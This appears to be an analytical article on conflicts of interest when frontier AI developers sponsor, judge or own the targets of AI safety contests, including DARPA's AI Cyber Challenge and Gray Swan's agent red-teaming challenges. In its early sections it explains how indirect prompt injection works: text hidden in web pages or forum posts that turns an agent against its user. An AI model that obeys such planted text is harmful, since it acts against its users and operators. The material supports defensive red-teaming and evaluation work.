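# Frontier AI developers as sponsors, judges and entrants in AI safety contests

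## What AI safety contests are and what developers do in them

An AI safety contest pays for results on the safety or security of artificial intelligence (AI), or on defences built with AI, and judges them against published criteria. Government agencies, security companies and AI companies have organised such contests. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, often take part. These frontier developers ("developers" for short) give prize money, lend their models, advise on the rules and sit on judging panels, and contestants often attack their models. A developer that has several of these roles in one contest may be able to sway a result in which it has a stake. The risk depends on which roles it had, and public records of these roles are incomplete.

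### Building, breaking and bounties

In a building contest, teams make a tool or a defence and the best one wins. One example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its counterpart for health, ARPA-H. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven finalist teams competed for a top prize of $4 million with automated systems they had built to find security flaws in open-source software and write patches for them.

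In a breaking contest, participants try to make a model violate its rules. One example is the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, named after its main sponsor, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The organiser, Gray Swan, offered $171,800 for attacks on anonymous models from March 8 to April 6, 2025, according to its contest page.

A bug bounty is an offer to pay for reported flaws, with no closing date and no winner. The company pays anyone whose report it accepts. OpenAI has run one for its products since April 2023. DARPA notes that bug bounties generally pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The line between a bounty and a contest isn't sharp. Within the UK AISI challenge, for example, Gray Swan also promised $300 to the first person to break a given model on all of a wave's target behaviours.

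Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, organised three of the five contests in the table below. Two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded it in 2023. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that use Gray Swan's services, and mentions that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An organiser can therefore have ties to developers that are separate from the developers' roles in the contest.

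### How participants reach a model, and how organisers score it

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that make it up. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers' software sends text to the model through an online interface and receives an answer, and the developer bills by the amount of text. Usage credits are a prepaid balance for those bills, and developers can give them away. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team.

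The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run the model on their own machine. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. Participants in a contest on such a model need no credits, and their attacks don't have to pass through the developer's servers.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone with worse intentions does. Developers do it in-house and hire outside firms for it, and a breaking contest opens the work to the public. A fixed list of test attacks is cheaper and easier to repeat, but the usual argument for contests is that such lists become outdated. Attackers adapt to each new defence, so a model can resist last year's attacks and still be vulnerable to this year's. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale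 Red-Teaming Competition* argues that people who invent attacks against real models give a better idea of how a defence will hold up. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until mid-2025 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It helped to analyse one of the contests below, so it is not an independent source, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Most of these contests concern agents, which are models that can use tools such as an inbox, a browser or a code editor to act on a user's behalf. The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input to make it act against its user's or operator's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking, the attacker hides the text in something the agent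 will read during a task, and the user may never see it. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives a web page and a forum post as examples of where the text might be hidden.

The usual score for a model in a breaking contest is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempts

A lower attack success rate means a more resistant model, at least against those attackers and on those tasks. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest on agents, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted every try, which gave 8,648 successes in 271,588 chats, or about 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634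 attacks that participants submitted would be equally correct and would give about 12.8%. Gray Swan (2025) also divided by chats in the UK AISI challenge, so the two contests share a denominator, but their tasks and rules for success differed.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published when the model is released. Outside red teaming can become part of the developer's own account of how safe its model is. Forbes counts 11 system cards for leading models that mention Gray Swan, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.

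### Why organisers turn to developers

Organisers want to test the models that people use, and many of those are closed. Anyone with an account can send text to these models, but the developer sets the terms of use and can shut down the account. A public contest in which hundreds or thousands of people try to make a model misbehave therefore needs the developer's consent.

Some tests also need active help from developers. Dziemian and colleagues had to ask some companies to switch off the separate filters around their models so that they could measure the models themselves. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, and Forbes describes a Gray Swan challenge in which participants attacked models before their public release. Developers can also attach conditions to their consent. Seven of the 22 models in the UK AISI challenge stayed anonymous after the results came out because their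 developers had asked for that.

The more obvious reason for organisers to involve developers is money. Gray Swan writes on the page for another contest, its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), that its industry partners "fund prizes and platform development". Sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the UK AISI challenge's prize pool to about $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*. Governments can also fund prizes. The top three prizes in DARPA's contest came to $8.5 million, while the largest developer-funded pool among the five contests was $500,000. An organiser with enough government funding doesn't need the developers' money, but it still needs their consent to test their closed models.

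Developers also give contests technical help, because they know their own models best. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support in the AI Cyber Challenge, and Meta advised Gray Swan on hosting SecAlign-70B, a Meta model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

In return, the developers mostly get data. After the UK AISI challenge, Gray Swan gave the co-sponsoring developers the full set of attacks, which they could use to test their next models. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, developers received only the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

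### The six parts

A developer can play six roles in a contest. As a sponsor, it funds the prizes or the running of the contest. As an access donor, it gives participants free or discounted use of its models. As an author of criteria, it helps choose the scenarios and decide what counts as a success and how much each success is worth. As a judge, it applies those criteria to the submissions. As an entrant, it competes for the prize. It can also be the owner of the target, the company whose model the participants attack.

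The organiser is separate from these six, although one company can be both organiser and sponsor, as OpenAI was in its gpt-oss-20b challenge. The roles of author and judge also overlap more than the definitions suggest. When software does the judging, whoever wrote the criteria has already decided most cases, and human judges mainly hear appeals. UK AISI's experts heard appeals in the challenge named after it and also helped calibrate the automated judge.

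Developers rarely seem to register as entrants, and none of the accounts of the five contests names one that did. In a breaking contest, the entrants are the attackers, but the organiser may well rank the models too, so a developer can receive a result without entering. After the UK AISI challenge, Gray Swan published a leaderboard of its ten best participants and, in the same post, a list of all 22 models in order of attack success rate, though none of the models' developers had signed up for the contest.

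Gray Swan required one account per person, banned automated tools, and warned that anyone who tried to identify the anonymous models might face disqualification. All five rules on the contest page apply to the attackers, and none mentions the companies whose models were under attack. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also paying for prizes.

The gpt-oss-20b challenge had only one target, OpenAI's own model, and the judges scored written reports of its flaws. The challenge didn't rank models, so OpenAI couldn't win or lose, but a serious flaw would still have reflected badly on its model.

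The table shows who filled each role in the five contests. "Not named" means that the account in the last row does not name anyone in that role.

| | AI Cyber Challenge | UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | gpt-oss-20b challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Indirect Prompt Injection Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2023 to August 2025 | March 8 to April 6, 2025 | August 5 to 26, 2025 (submissions) | Three weeks; results in March 2026 | From October 20, 2026; new scenarios through November 2 |
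| Kind | Building | Breaking | Breaking | Breaking | Breaking |
| Organiser | DARPA, with ARPA-H | Gray Swan | OpenAI, on the platform Kaggle | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |
| Sponsor | DARPA and ARPA-H | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | OpenAI | UK AISI and several developers | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI |
| Access donor | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Microsoft gave cloud credits | Not named | OpenAI, through open weights | Not named | Not named |
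| Author of criteria | DARPA; Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation advised the organisers | Gray Swan; UK AISI and US AISI helped calibrate the automated judge | OpenAI | Gray Swan, with advice from Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI | Not named |
| Judge | A scoring algorithm | Automated judges; UK AISI and US AISI on appeals | Experts from several labs, including OpenAI | Automated checks and a language model | Not named |
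| Entrant | Seven finalist teams, including university and security-company teams | Individual members of the public | Researchers, developers and hobbyists | Individual members of the public | Individual members of the public |
| Owner of the target | None; the targets were open-source programs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the unnamed owners of seven models | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Not named |
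| Account | DARPA | Gray Swan | Infosecurity Magazine | Dziemian and colleagues | Kahn |

The table lists the organiser as author of the criteria for the AI Cyber Challenge, the UK AISI challenge and the gpt-oss-20b challenge. These entries are less certain than some others because they are inferred, reasonably, from the fact that the organiser ran the contest.

OpenAI's part in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is less clear. Dziemian names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as collaborators on the design. The more specific statement of contributions at the end of the paper credits Anthropic with proposing the competition and making suggestions on its design, Meta with helping to develop the scenarios, and OpenAI with giving feedback on the paper. If the statement is complete, OpenAI did not contribute to the criteria, so that cell does not list it. The paper also does not name the developers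 that sponsored the competition. They may be OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, which Gray Swan listed as general sponsors of its platform in late 2025.

Sponsors and judges can also join after a contest has started. Google DeepMind and Anthropic became sponsors of the UK AISI challenge while it was running. Gray Swan (2025) later announced US AISI as co-judge on April 2, four days before the challenge closed.

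## When a developer's part in a contest is a conflict of interest

The term "conflict of interest" is narrower than its everyday use suggests, and a developer can have several roles in a contest without having one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave credits and technical support, and neither role required them to judge anything. Most of the literature on conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for research on their own drugs.

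### Thompson's definition

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1993), which Spevick quotes in full in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003). It is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional has a duty to protect, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional cares about, such as money. In a safety contest, the primary interest is a valid result, and those who write the criteria, apply them and report the scores owe it to the public.

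Thompson wrote that judgment "tends" to be unduly influenced, while a committee of the US National Academies later wrote of a "risk" of undue influence. Under either wording, the conflict lies in the situation and not in anyone's behaviour. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* likewise treats a conflict as a potential for biased behaviour, which exists whether or not the behaviour follows. Lemmens and Singer (1998), in *Bioethics for clinicians*, add that being in a conflict of interest is not inherently unethical. Thompson also thought that the secondary interest was usually legitimate in itself, and there is nothing wrong with a developer wanting its model to look safe.

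A conflict of interest is different from bias, which is an actual error in one direction and can occur without any conflict. After the UK AISI challenge, Andy Zou and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on 19 models for *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and used OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the 19, to judge the outcomes. If a model judges its own output more leniently than other models' output, o4-mini's score would be wrong even if nobody stood to gain from the choice of judge.

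A conflict of interest differs from corruption, which involves a deal, such as a payment for a verdict. A judge with a conflict of interest needn't have made any deal and may sincerely believe they are being fair.

Sharing a developer's opinion is not in itself a conflict of interest. An academic judge may agree with OpenAI that prompt injection is the most urgent problem in AI security. If the academic gains nothing from holding that view, there is no secondary interest and so no conflict. It is less clear whether there is a conflict if the academic hopes for a grant from OpenAI. Even without a conflict, a panel of people who all agree may choose poor criteria.

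*The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how one medical society wrote its treatment advice, summarises how the National Academies weigh conflicts of interest. The likelihood of harm depends on how valuable the secondary interest is, how extensive the relationship is, and how much discretion the professional has. Its seriousness depends partly on how much the primary interest matters. Discretion is probably the most useful of these factors for contests, because it varies so much between them. A person who scores written reports of flaws, as the judges in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge did, has far more discretion than a program that checks whether an agent deleted a file.

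### Personal and institutional conflicts

A conflict of interest is personal when it comes from an individual's own interests, such as shares, a salary or a board seat, and institutional when it comes from the interests of the organisation the individual works for. The National Academies warn about both in medical research. In a contest, a judge who owns shares in a developer has a personal conflict. An organiser that earns money from developers has an institutional conflict, even if none of its staff own shares in one.

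The paper on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, by Dziemian and colleagues, compares models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic with their competitors' models, and 17 of its 31 authors work for those three companies. The author list gives these affiliations, and a statement at the end credits Gray Swan with writing the paper. Readers can therefore see that the companies had an interest in the paper, but not how much any of the 17 employees could decide, which matters more for the result.

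### How two roles can move a result

A sponsor often owns one of the models being attacked. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, Reflection AI is co-sponsoring the Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge, which includes its own model, Beam. The conflict of interest is usually the organiser's, because the organiser has a duty to score all models by the same standard but also an interest in getting the sponsor's money for the next contest. It could lower the attack success rate against the sponsor's model by dropping a scenario on which that model does badly, or by making the test for a successful attack stricter.

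But sponsors want data on successful attacks as well as low scores, so a contest that finds few flaws gives them poor value for their money. The best outcome for a developer may be a long private list of flaws with a flattering public score, or with no public score at all. Anonymity makes it possible to have no public score, as it did for the seven unnamed models in the UK AISI challenge, though it isn't public whether their developers were sponsors.

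Having several sponsors may reduce the conflict of interest in how developers are ranked, because one developer can move up only if another moves down. It doesn't reduce the conflict over the overall level of the scores, because all of the sponsors look better if the criteria make every attack harder.

The conflict is more direct when a judge works for the developer of the model being tested. The judge has a duty to treat all submissions alike, but also an interest in rejecting successful attacks on their employer's model, because rejecting them would make its reported attack success rate too low. When a model is hard to break, a few decisions can noticeably change that rate. Software judged the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but its results illustrate the effect. About 60 of 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, or 0.5%. If a judge had rejected ten borderline attacks, the rate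 would have been about 0.4%. Ten rejections would have barely changed the 8.5% rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants broke nearly 1,700 times. In the gpt-oss-20b challenge, OpenAI's experts were on the panel and could in principle have marked a serious flaw in OpenAI's model as minor. They could also have overcompensated and been too harsh.

A judge may instead work for a rival of the target's developer. This judge has the same duty but an interest in accepting doubtful attacks, which would make the attack success rate too high. If a contest ranks both companies' models, the judge also has a reason to reject doubtful attacks on their own employer's model. If some of the other labs on the gpt-oss-20b panel compete with OpenAI, their interests may partly offset those of OpenAI's own experts. It wouldn't be safe for an organiser to rely on this, since rival developers also share an interest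 in avoiding findings that make the whole industry look careless.

In a building contest, the main concern is that whoever writes the criteria may also work for an entrant. Their duty is to reward what the contest is meant to produce, but they have an interest in rewarding what their employer's entry already does well. For example, a company whose tool is good at finding software flaws but bad at fixing them would want more points for finding flaws. Criteria that gave those points would raise its score even if every judge were fair. This bias is harder to detect than a judge's, because rescoring the entries under the same criteria would give the same winner.

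None of the accounts of the five contests describes that exact pairing. The closest case is a developer that helps write the criteria and also owns a target. Anthropic advised on the design of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and its Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. The design may have favored Claude, but there is some evidence against this. Claude models had also been the most resistant in the UK AISI challenge, where Anthropic's only known roles were owning a target and joining partway through as a sponsor. Meta also advised on the Arena, but its SecAlign-70B was not among the most resistant models. The differences between models are probably real, even if the design affected their exact size.

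### What US prize law covers

US federal agencies have had a general power to run prize competitions since January 2011. The rules are in *Prize competitions* (15 U.S.C. § 3719). An agency may appoint judges from the private sector. A judge may not be an employee, officer, director or agent of any entity that is a "registered participant", or have a personal or financial interest in it. Family or financial ties to an individual registered participant also disqualify a judge. Agencies may accept money from companies for a competition, but may not give a donor "any special consideration" in return.

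These rules suit a contest in which companies compete for a prize much better than they suit a breaking contest. Suppose an agency offers the public a prize for attacks on a developer's model and appoints one of the developer's employees as a judge. The attackers are the registered participants. The developer only owns the target, so it hasn't registered, and on a literal reading the ban doesn't apply to its employee.

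A developer that only donates access falls outside the ban in the same way. In a building contest, teams may build on different developers' models, and each developer would like a team using its model to win, for the publicity. Under this clause, an employee of any of these developers could still judge the contest if they had no disqualifying tie to a team.

The clause on donations doesn't fill this gap, because it only bars an agency from giving favours in return for a donation, and a conflict of interest can exist without such a deal. For example, an agency might choose a donor's engineer as a judge simply because she knows the model best. The clause also comes at the end of a passage about funds, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether usage credits, which give free access to a model, count as a donation.

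Other rules may fill part of this gap. Section 3719 also requires agencies to develop guidelines for ensuring that panels are "fairly balanced" and transparent, and an agency could use its guidelines to exclude the target's owner. General ethics law may also apply to outside judges. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes DARPA's partner ARPA-H, explains in *Prize Contests Under the America COMPETES Act* that outsiders whom the government retains as judges become special government employees. They must file a confidential financial disclosure and are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of title 18. That law can cover a matter that affects the finances of a judge's employer, even if the employer hasn't registered for the competition. A developer's employee might therefore be barred from judging if the result would affect the developer's finances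 directly enough.

HHS also says that people who give technical advice on the entries but don't make the final selection are not judges, so the restrictions in section 3719 don't apply to them. This matters for AI contests because technical adviser is the role a developer is most likely to have. An adviser who tells a panel that an attack is trivial may have as much influence as someone with a vote.

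Section 3719 applies to few AI safety contests. Gray Swan and OpenAI organised theirs as private companies, and a government institute's help with judging doesn't make a private contest a federal prize competition. Only DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could have come under section 3719, and it may not have. The section doesn't affect agencies' other prize powers, and the defence department has its own in section 4025 of title 10. DARPA used an earlier version of that power for its 2004 race for driverless vehicles. If it used the same power for the AI Cyber Challenge, section 3719's ban on judges' ties to entrants did not apply, but which power it used is unconfirmed. The ban would have made little practical difference to the final, because an algorithm scored the teams.

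### Whether sponsorship shifts findings

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which they updated in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They collected 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship, and combined the comparisons where they could. Their main measure was the risk ratio:

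risk ratio = share of sponsored studies with a favourable finding ÷ share of other studies with a favourable finding

Sponsored studies had favourable results on whether a treatment works 1.27 times as often as unsponsored studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the unsponsored studies had favourable results, for example, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also had favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For favourable findings on harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to tell whether sponsorship makes a difference.

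The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which keeps people unaware of who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This suggests much of the difference comes from decisions that the standard checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcomes on which it does best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

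The review is limited because sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random, and companies may choose to pay for studies of products they already expect to succeed. The papers also differed in what they counted as sponsorship and as a favourable finding. A ratio above 1 across many studies doesn't show that any particular study is biased.

Sponsors could influence contests in much the same ways as drug trials. An organiser can hide the models' names from participants and use impartial judges, and still favour a sponsor through its choice of scenarios, model versions or which scores to publish. The size of the effect could be quite different, though. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product and analyses the data, while in most of the contests above a separate organiser did this work. Contests also tend to have several competing sponsors. I doubt that anyone could yet measure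 the effect for AI contests as the Cochrane review did for medicine, because so few contests run without developers' money. Of the five contests here, only the AI Cyber Challenge had prizes that developers didn't help fund, and no developer's model was under attack there.

### Gray Swan's ties to developers

An organiser can have a conflict of interest through the people who lead it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. The committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, before Gray Swan's contests in the table, and still chaired the committee when Axios published *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* in September 2026.

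This fits Thompson's definition, to the extent that Kolter has a say in the contests. Gray Swan owes the public an even-handed comparison. Kolter also has duties to OpenAI, and a low attack success rate for its models would reflect well on the practices that his committee oversees. The conflict would tend to make the reported attack success rates too low for OpenAI's models or too high for its rivals'. How serious it is depends on how much Kolter decides about scenarios, judging and publication, which the contest papers don't make clear. Dziemian and colleagues name him as one of their two senior authors, but their statement of contributions describes the work only by organisation.

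The same paper gives Kolter's affiliation as Gray Swan. He also co-wrote *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, whose preprint lists additional author affiliations with Carnegie Mellon, the University of Oxford and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Neither list of affiliations includes his post at OpenAI. The post is public knowledge, but readers would need to know about it already or look it up.

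Neither paper contains evidence that Kolter's post changed a result. Anthropic's models had the lowest attack success rates in both contests, so strong favouritism towards OpenAI seems unlikely, though a smaller effect further down the rankings would be hard to see. Zou and colleagues include one caveat that helps OpenAI, noting that its o3 model joined the UK AISI challenge late, which may have raised its attack success rate. This seems reasonable, since participants had had weeks of practice by then.

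Gray Swan's business creates a separate, institutional conflict of interest. Gray Swan (2024) describes its aim as making products useful to all AI developers, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. But it also has a reason to show that models are easy to attack, because this creates demand for its products. These interests push scores in opposite directions, and the results don't suggest that either dominates. Google DeepMind is among the company's reported customers, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

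Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and another member of Kolter's committee, has a comparable pair of roles. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while serving as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which evaluates developers' models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his CAISI role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement included no similar arrangement for Kolter at Gray Swan, but it was about Christiano, so the omission isn't evidence that no arrangement exists.

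Gray Swan has publicly dealt with a personal conflict before, over a bill rather than a contest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a financial stake in Gray Swan and helped to draft SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reports that critics saw a conflict of interest because the bill would have required companies to use auditing tools. Gray Swan replied in July 2024 that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and that its business did not depend on the bill. It nevertheless announced that Hendrycks had decided to sell his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The statement is first-hand evidence of his decision, but not that the sale went through.

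Hendrycks could remove his financial interest by giving up shares, but Kolter's conflict comes from holding positions at two organisations, so selling shares in one of them would not end it. Hendrycks also had ties of that sort. In November 2024, Goldman reported that he was advising Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, for $1 a year and no equity. xAI's models were among the targets in the UK AISI challenge four months later, and Hendrycks is an author of the paper on its results. Any conflict there came from the advisory relationship, since $1 a year is too little to influence anyone.

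## Donated model access

A developer that donates model access to contestants may get publicity, data or customers in return. The AI Cyber Challenge is the best-documented case. DARPA published the rules and the value of the donations, and organisers and finalists later published what each team spent on each company's models.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

The White House launched the contest in August 2023 and named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. In March 2024, seven small businesses won $1 million each to develop systems that find and patch flaws. A panel of government experts had scored their written proposals, according to DARPA (2024).

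Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported that the seven finalists received $2 million each. DARPA (2025) put the total prize money, including the final prizes, at more than $29 million.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scored round of the final. Its authors include staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest with DARPA, and members of three finalist teams. The systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 modified versions of real C and Java programs. The 48 versions that counted towards the score contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. According to DARPA, the teams together found 54 and patched 43.

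DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the score for each program as:

score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles)

A proof, meaning an input that made the program crash, earned up to 2 points, and a working patch earned up to 6. A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether an automated bug report was correct. A bundle, which linked the findings about a single flaw, could add up to 7 points, or subtract up to 7 if the links were wrong. Proofs and patches gradually lost up to half their value by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points.

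The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost about 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost about 13%. The penalty decided second place. Theori lost 16.3 points to it, finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less as a result.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to stability, because several systems broke down partway through the round.

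### What the credits were worth

The three gifts of $350,000 for the final came to $1.05 million, or $150,000 per finalist. For the semifinal, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each given $5,000 per team, and Microsoft had given Azure cloud computing credits, which DARPA also valued at $5,000 per team.

Press reports gave much larger figures. Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had each provided more than $1 million in credits, and Infosecurity Magazine reported much the same. Someone may have mistaken the combined total for each company's share. The figure may also have come from Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which offered $5,000 per team "up to $1 million in total". Google would have needed 200 qualifying teams to reach that limit. Supporting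 the 42 teams in the semifinal would have cost $210,000.

The credits were small next to the prizes. A finalist's $150,000 in credits was less than 4% of the first prize and 7.5% of the $2 million it had already won in the semifinal. The finalists could have bought the same access themselves. The earlier, smaller gifts may have mattered more because most teams in the semifinal hadn't won anything yet.

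DARPA also reports that teams spent about $152 per competition task on average. At that rate, $150,000 would pay for nearly 1,000 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the seven teams spent about $355,000 on models and cloud computing in the scored round, or roughly $960 per team for each of the 53 programs. That is hard to reconcile with $152 per task, but DARPA doesn't define a task and may have counted several per program, such as finding a flaw and patching it.

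Each team had a model budget of $50,000 for the scored round, and none came close to spending it all. Together they spent about $79,000 of the $350,000 available. It is unclear how this budget relates to the donated $150,000, which DARPA describes as support for development. The table compares the donations with spending in the scored round.

| Company | Credits donated for the final | Spending on its models in the scored round | Share of model spending |
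|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $350,000 | about $54,800 | 69% |
| OpenAI | $350,000 | about $19,700 | 25% |
| Google | $350,000 | about $4,600 | 6% |
| xAI | None reported | under $100 | under 1% |

The organisers priced model use at the companies' public rates. A gift of credits usually costs the donor less than that, because the list price also has to cover research, training and profit. The direct cost is roughly:

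cost to donor = face value × share of credits used × (cost of running the model ÷ list price)

Suppose that teams used 60% of their credits and that running the model cost 40% of the list price. A gift of $350,000 in credits would then cost the donor $84,000. Both percentages are invented because the real ones aren't public. If the developer was short of computing power, the true cost would be closer to the list price, because each donated query would displace one from a paying customer.

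Credits can also be worth less than their face value to the team receiving them. A team can spend cash on any model or on engineers, but can spend Google's credits only with Google. A finalist that wanted to use only Anthropic's models would have had little use for two-thirds of its $150,000. An organiser that adds cash and credits together to show each sponsor's contribution can therefore overstate how much the companies that gave credits contributed.

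### What a donor could gain

The donors' most certain benefit was publicity. The White House named the four companies in the headline of its launch announcement, and DARPA named them again when it announced the winners. Google also used its post about the contest to promote a cloud-credit programme for start-ups and demonstrations of its security products at DEF CON, the hacker conference that hosted the semifinal. All the donors got this publicity whichever team won, so a donor would have had reason to favour a team only if that team relied unusually heavily on the donor's models.

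Usage data could be worth more to a developer than publicity. Some of the best security teams spent two years working out how to get language models to find and fix flaws, and a developer would learn from their queries what worked. The developer's terms of service, which DARPA required teams to follow, determine whether it may keep these queries or train on them.

DARPA also collected the models' inputs and outputs during the rounds, and planned to publish the contest's telemetry. If it publishes these records in full, the donors' rivals will be able to study them too. But perhaps only the donors and the teams themselves have the queries that teams sent while developing their systems. There is no public evidence that any donor used these queries to improve its models.

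A donor could also gain if teams designed their systems around its model and then found it hard to switch. The semifinal rules made this more likely. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required teams to send every query through a single gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft's Azure, and to use only models that the organisers had designated. Teams could not train or fine-tune their own. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) calls the end of this ban possibly the most significant policy change for the final. In the final, teams could use custom models if they got approval a week ahead, published the weights and gave the organisers everything needed to reproduce the model.

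Only two teams fine-tuned open models, according to Zhang and colleagues, and only one deployed them. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) identifies that team as Team Atlanta, which had adapted a small version of Meta's Llama to analyse C code. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was costly and uncertain, while prompting a commercial model was more predictable. Free credits presumably made commercial models more attractive still, but probably not by much, since the finalists had plenty of money.

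However, the teams weren't tied to one developer. Five of the seven used LiteLLM, software that lets a program switch between companies' models, and all seven paid for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the scored round. Switching still takes work, because instructions written for one model may work less well with another. Trail of Bits spent nearly all of its model budget on Anthropic's models, so it would have had more to redo than Team Atlanta, which spread its spending across three companies.

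The contest depended most on Microsoft, though this had little to do with donated credits. In the final, teams had to run their systems, including any custom models, on Azure. The organisers paid for this, and the teams used about $277,000 of Azure computing in the scored round, three and a half times what they spent on all language models together. Requiring one cloud service may be reasonable, since it makes the contest easier to run and the teams easier to compare. But anyone studying donors' influence by looking only at model credits would overlook this dependence on Microsoft.

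Three Team Atlanta authors list Microsoft as an affiliation in the 2026 retrospective, and two of them note that they did the work mainly at Georgia Tech. These affiliations don't show whether any of the three worked for Microsoft during the contest, so they aren't evidence of a conflict of interest at the time.

A more ordinary return for the donors is future customers, because anyone who runs a finalist's system needs a language model and will often buy access from one of the donors. The results were also good advertising for the models. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, with Theori and Fuzzing Brain the only exceptions, and Trail of Bits (2025) described its spending on models as "money well-spent".

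Spending and scores would rise and fall together even if extra queries did nothing, because a system that crashes stops both sending queries and scoring. Lacrosse, which finished last and spent only about $600 on models, crashed and never recovered. The flaws that teams found are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard tool that feeds programs random inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Six of the seven teams found between 7 and 16 flaws that this tool had missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models. That supports the case for buying model access in general, but it doesn't favour any one donor.

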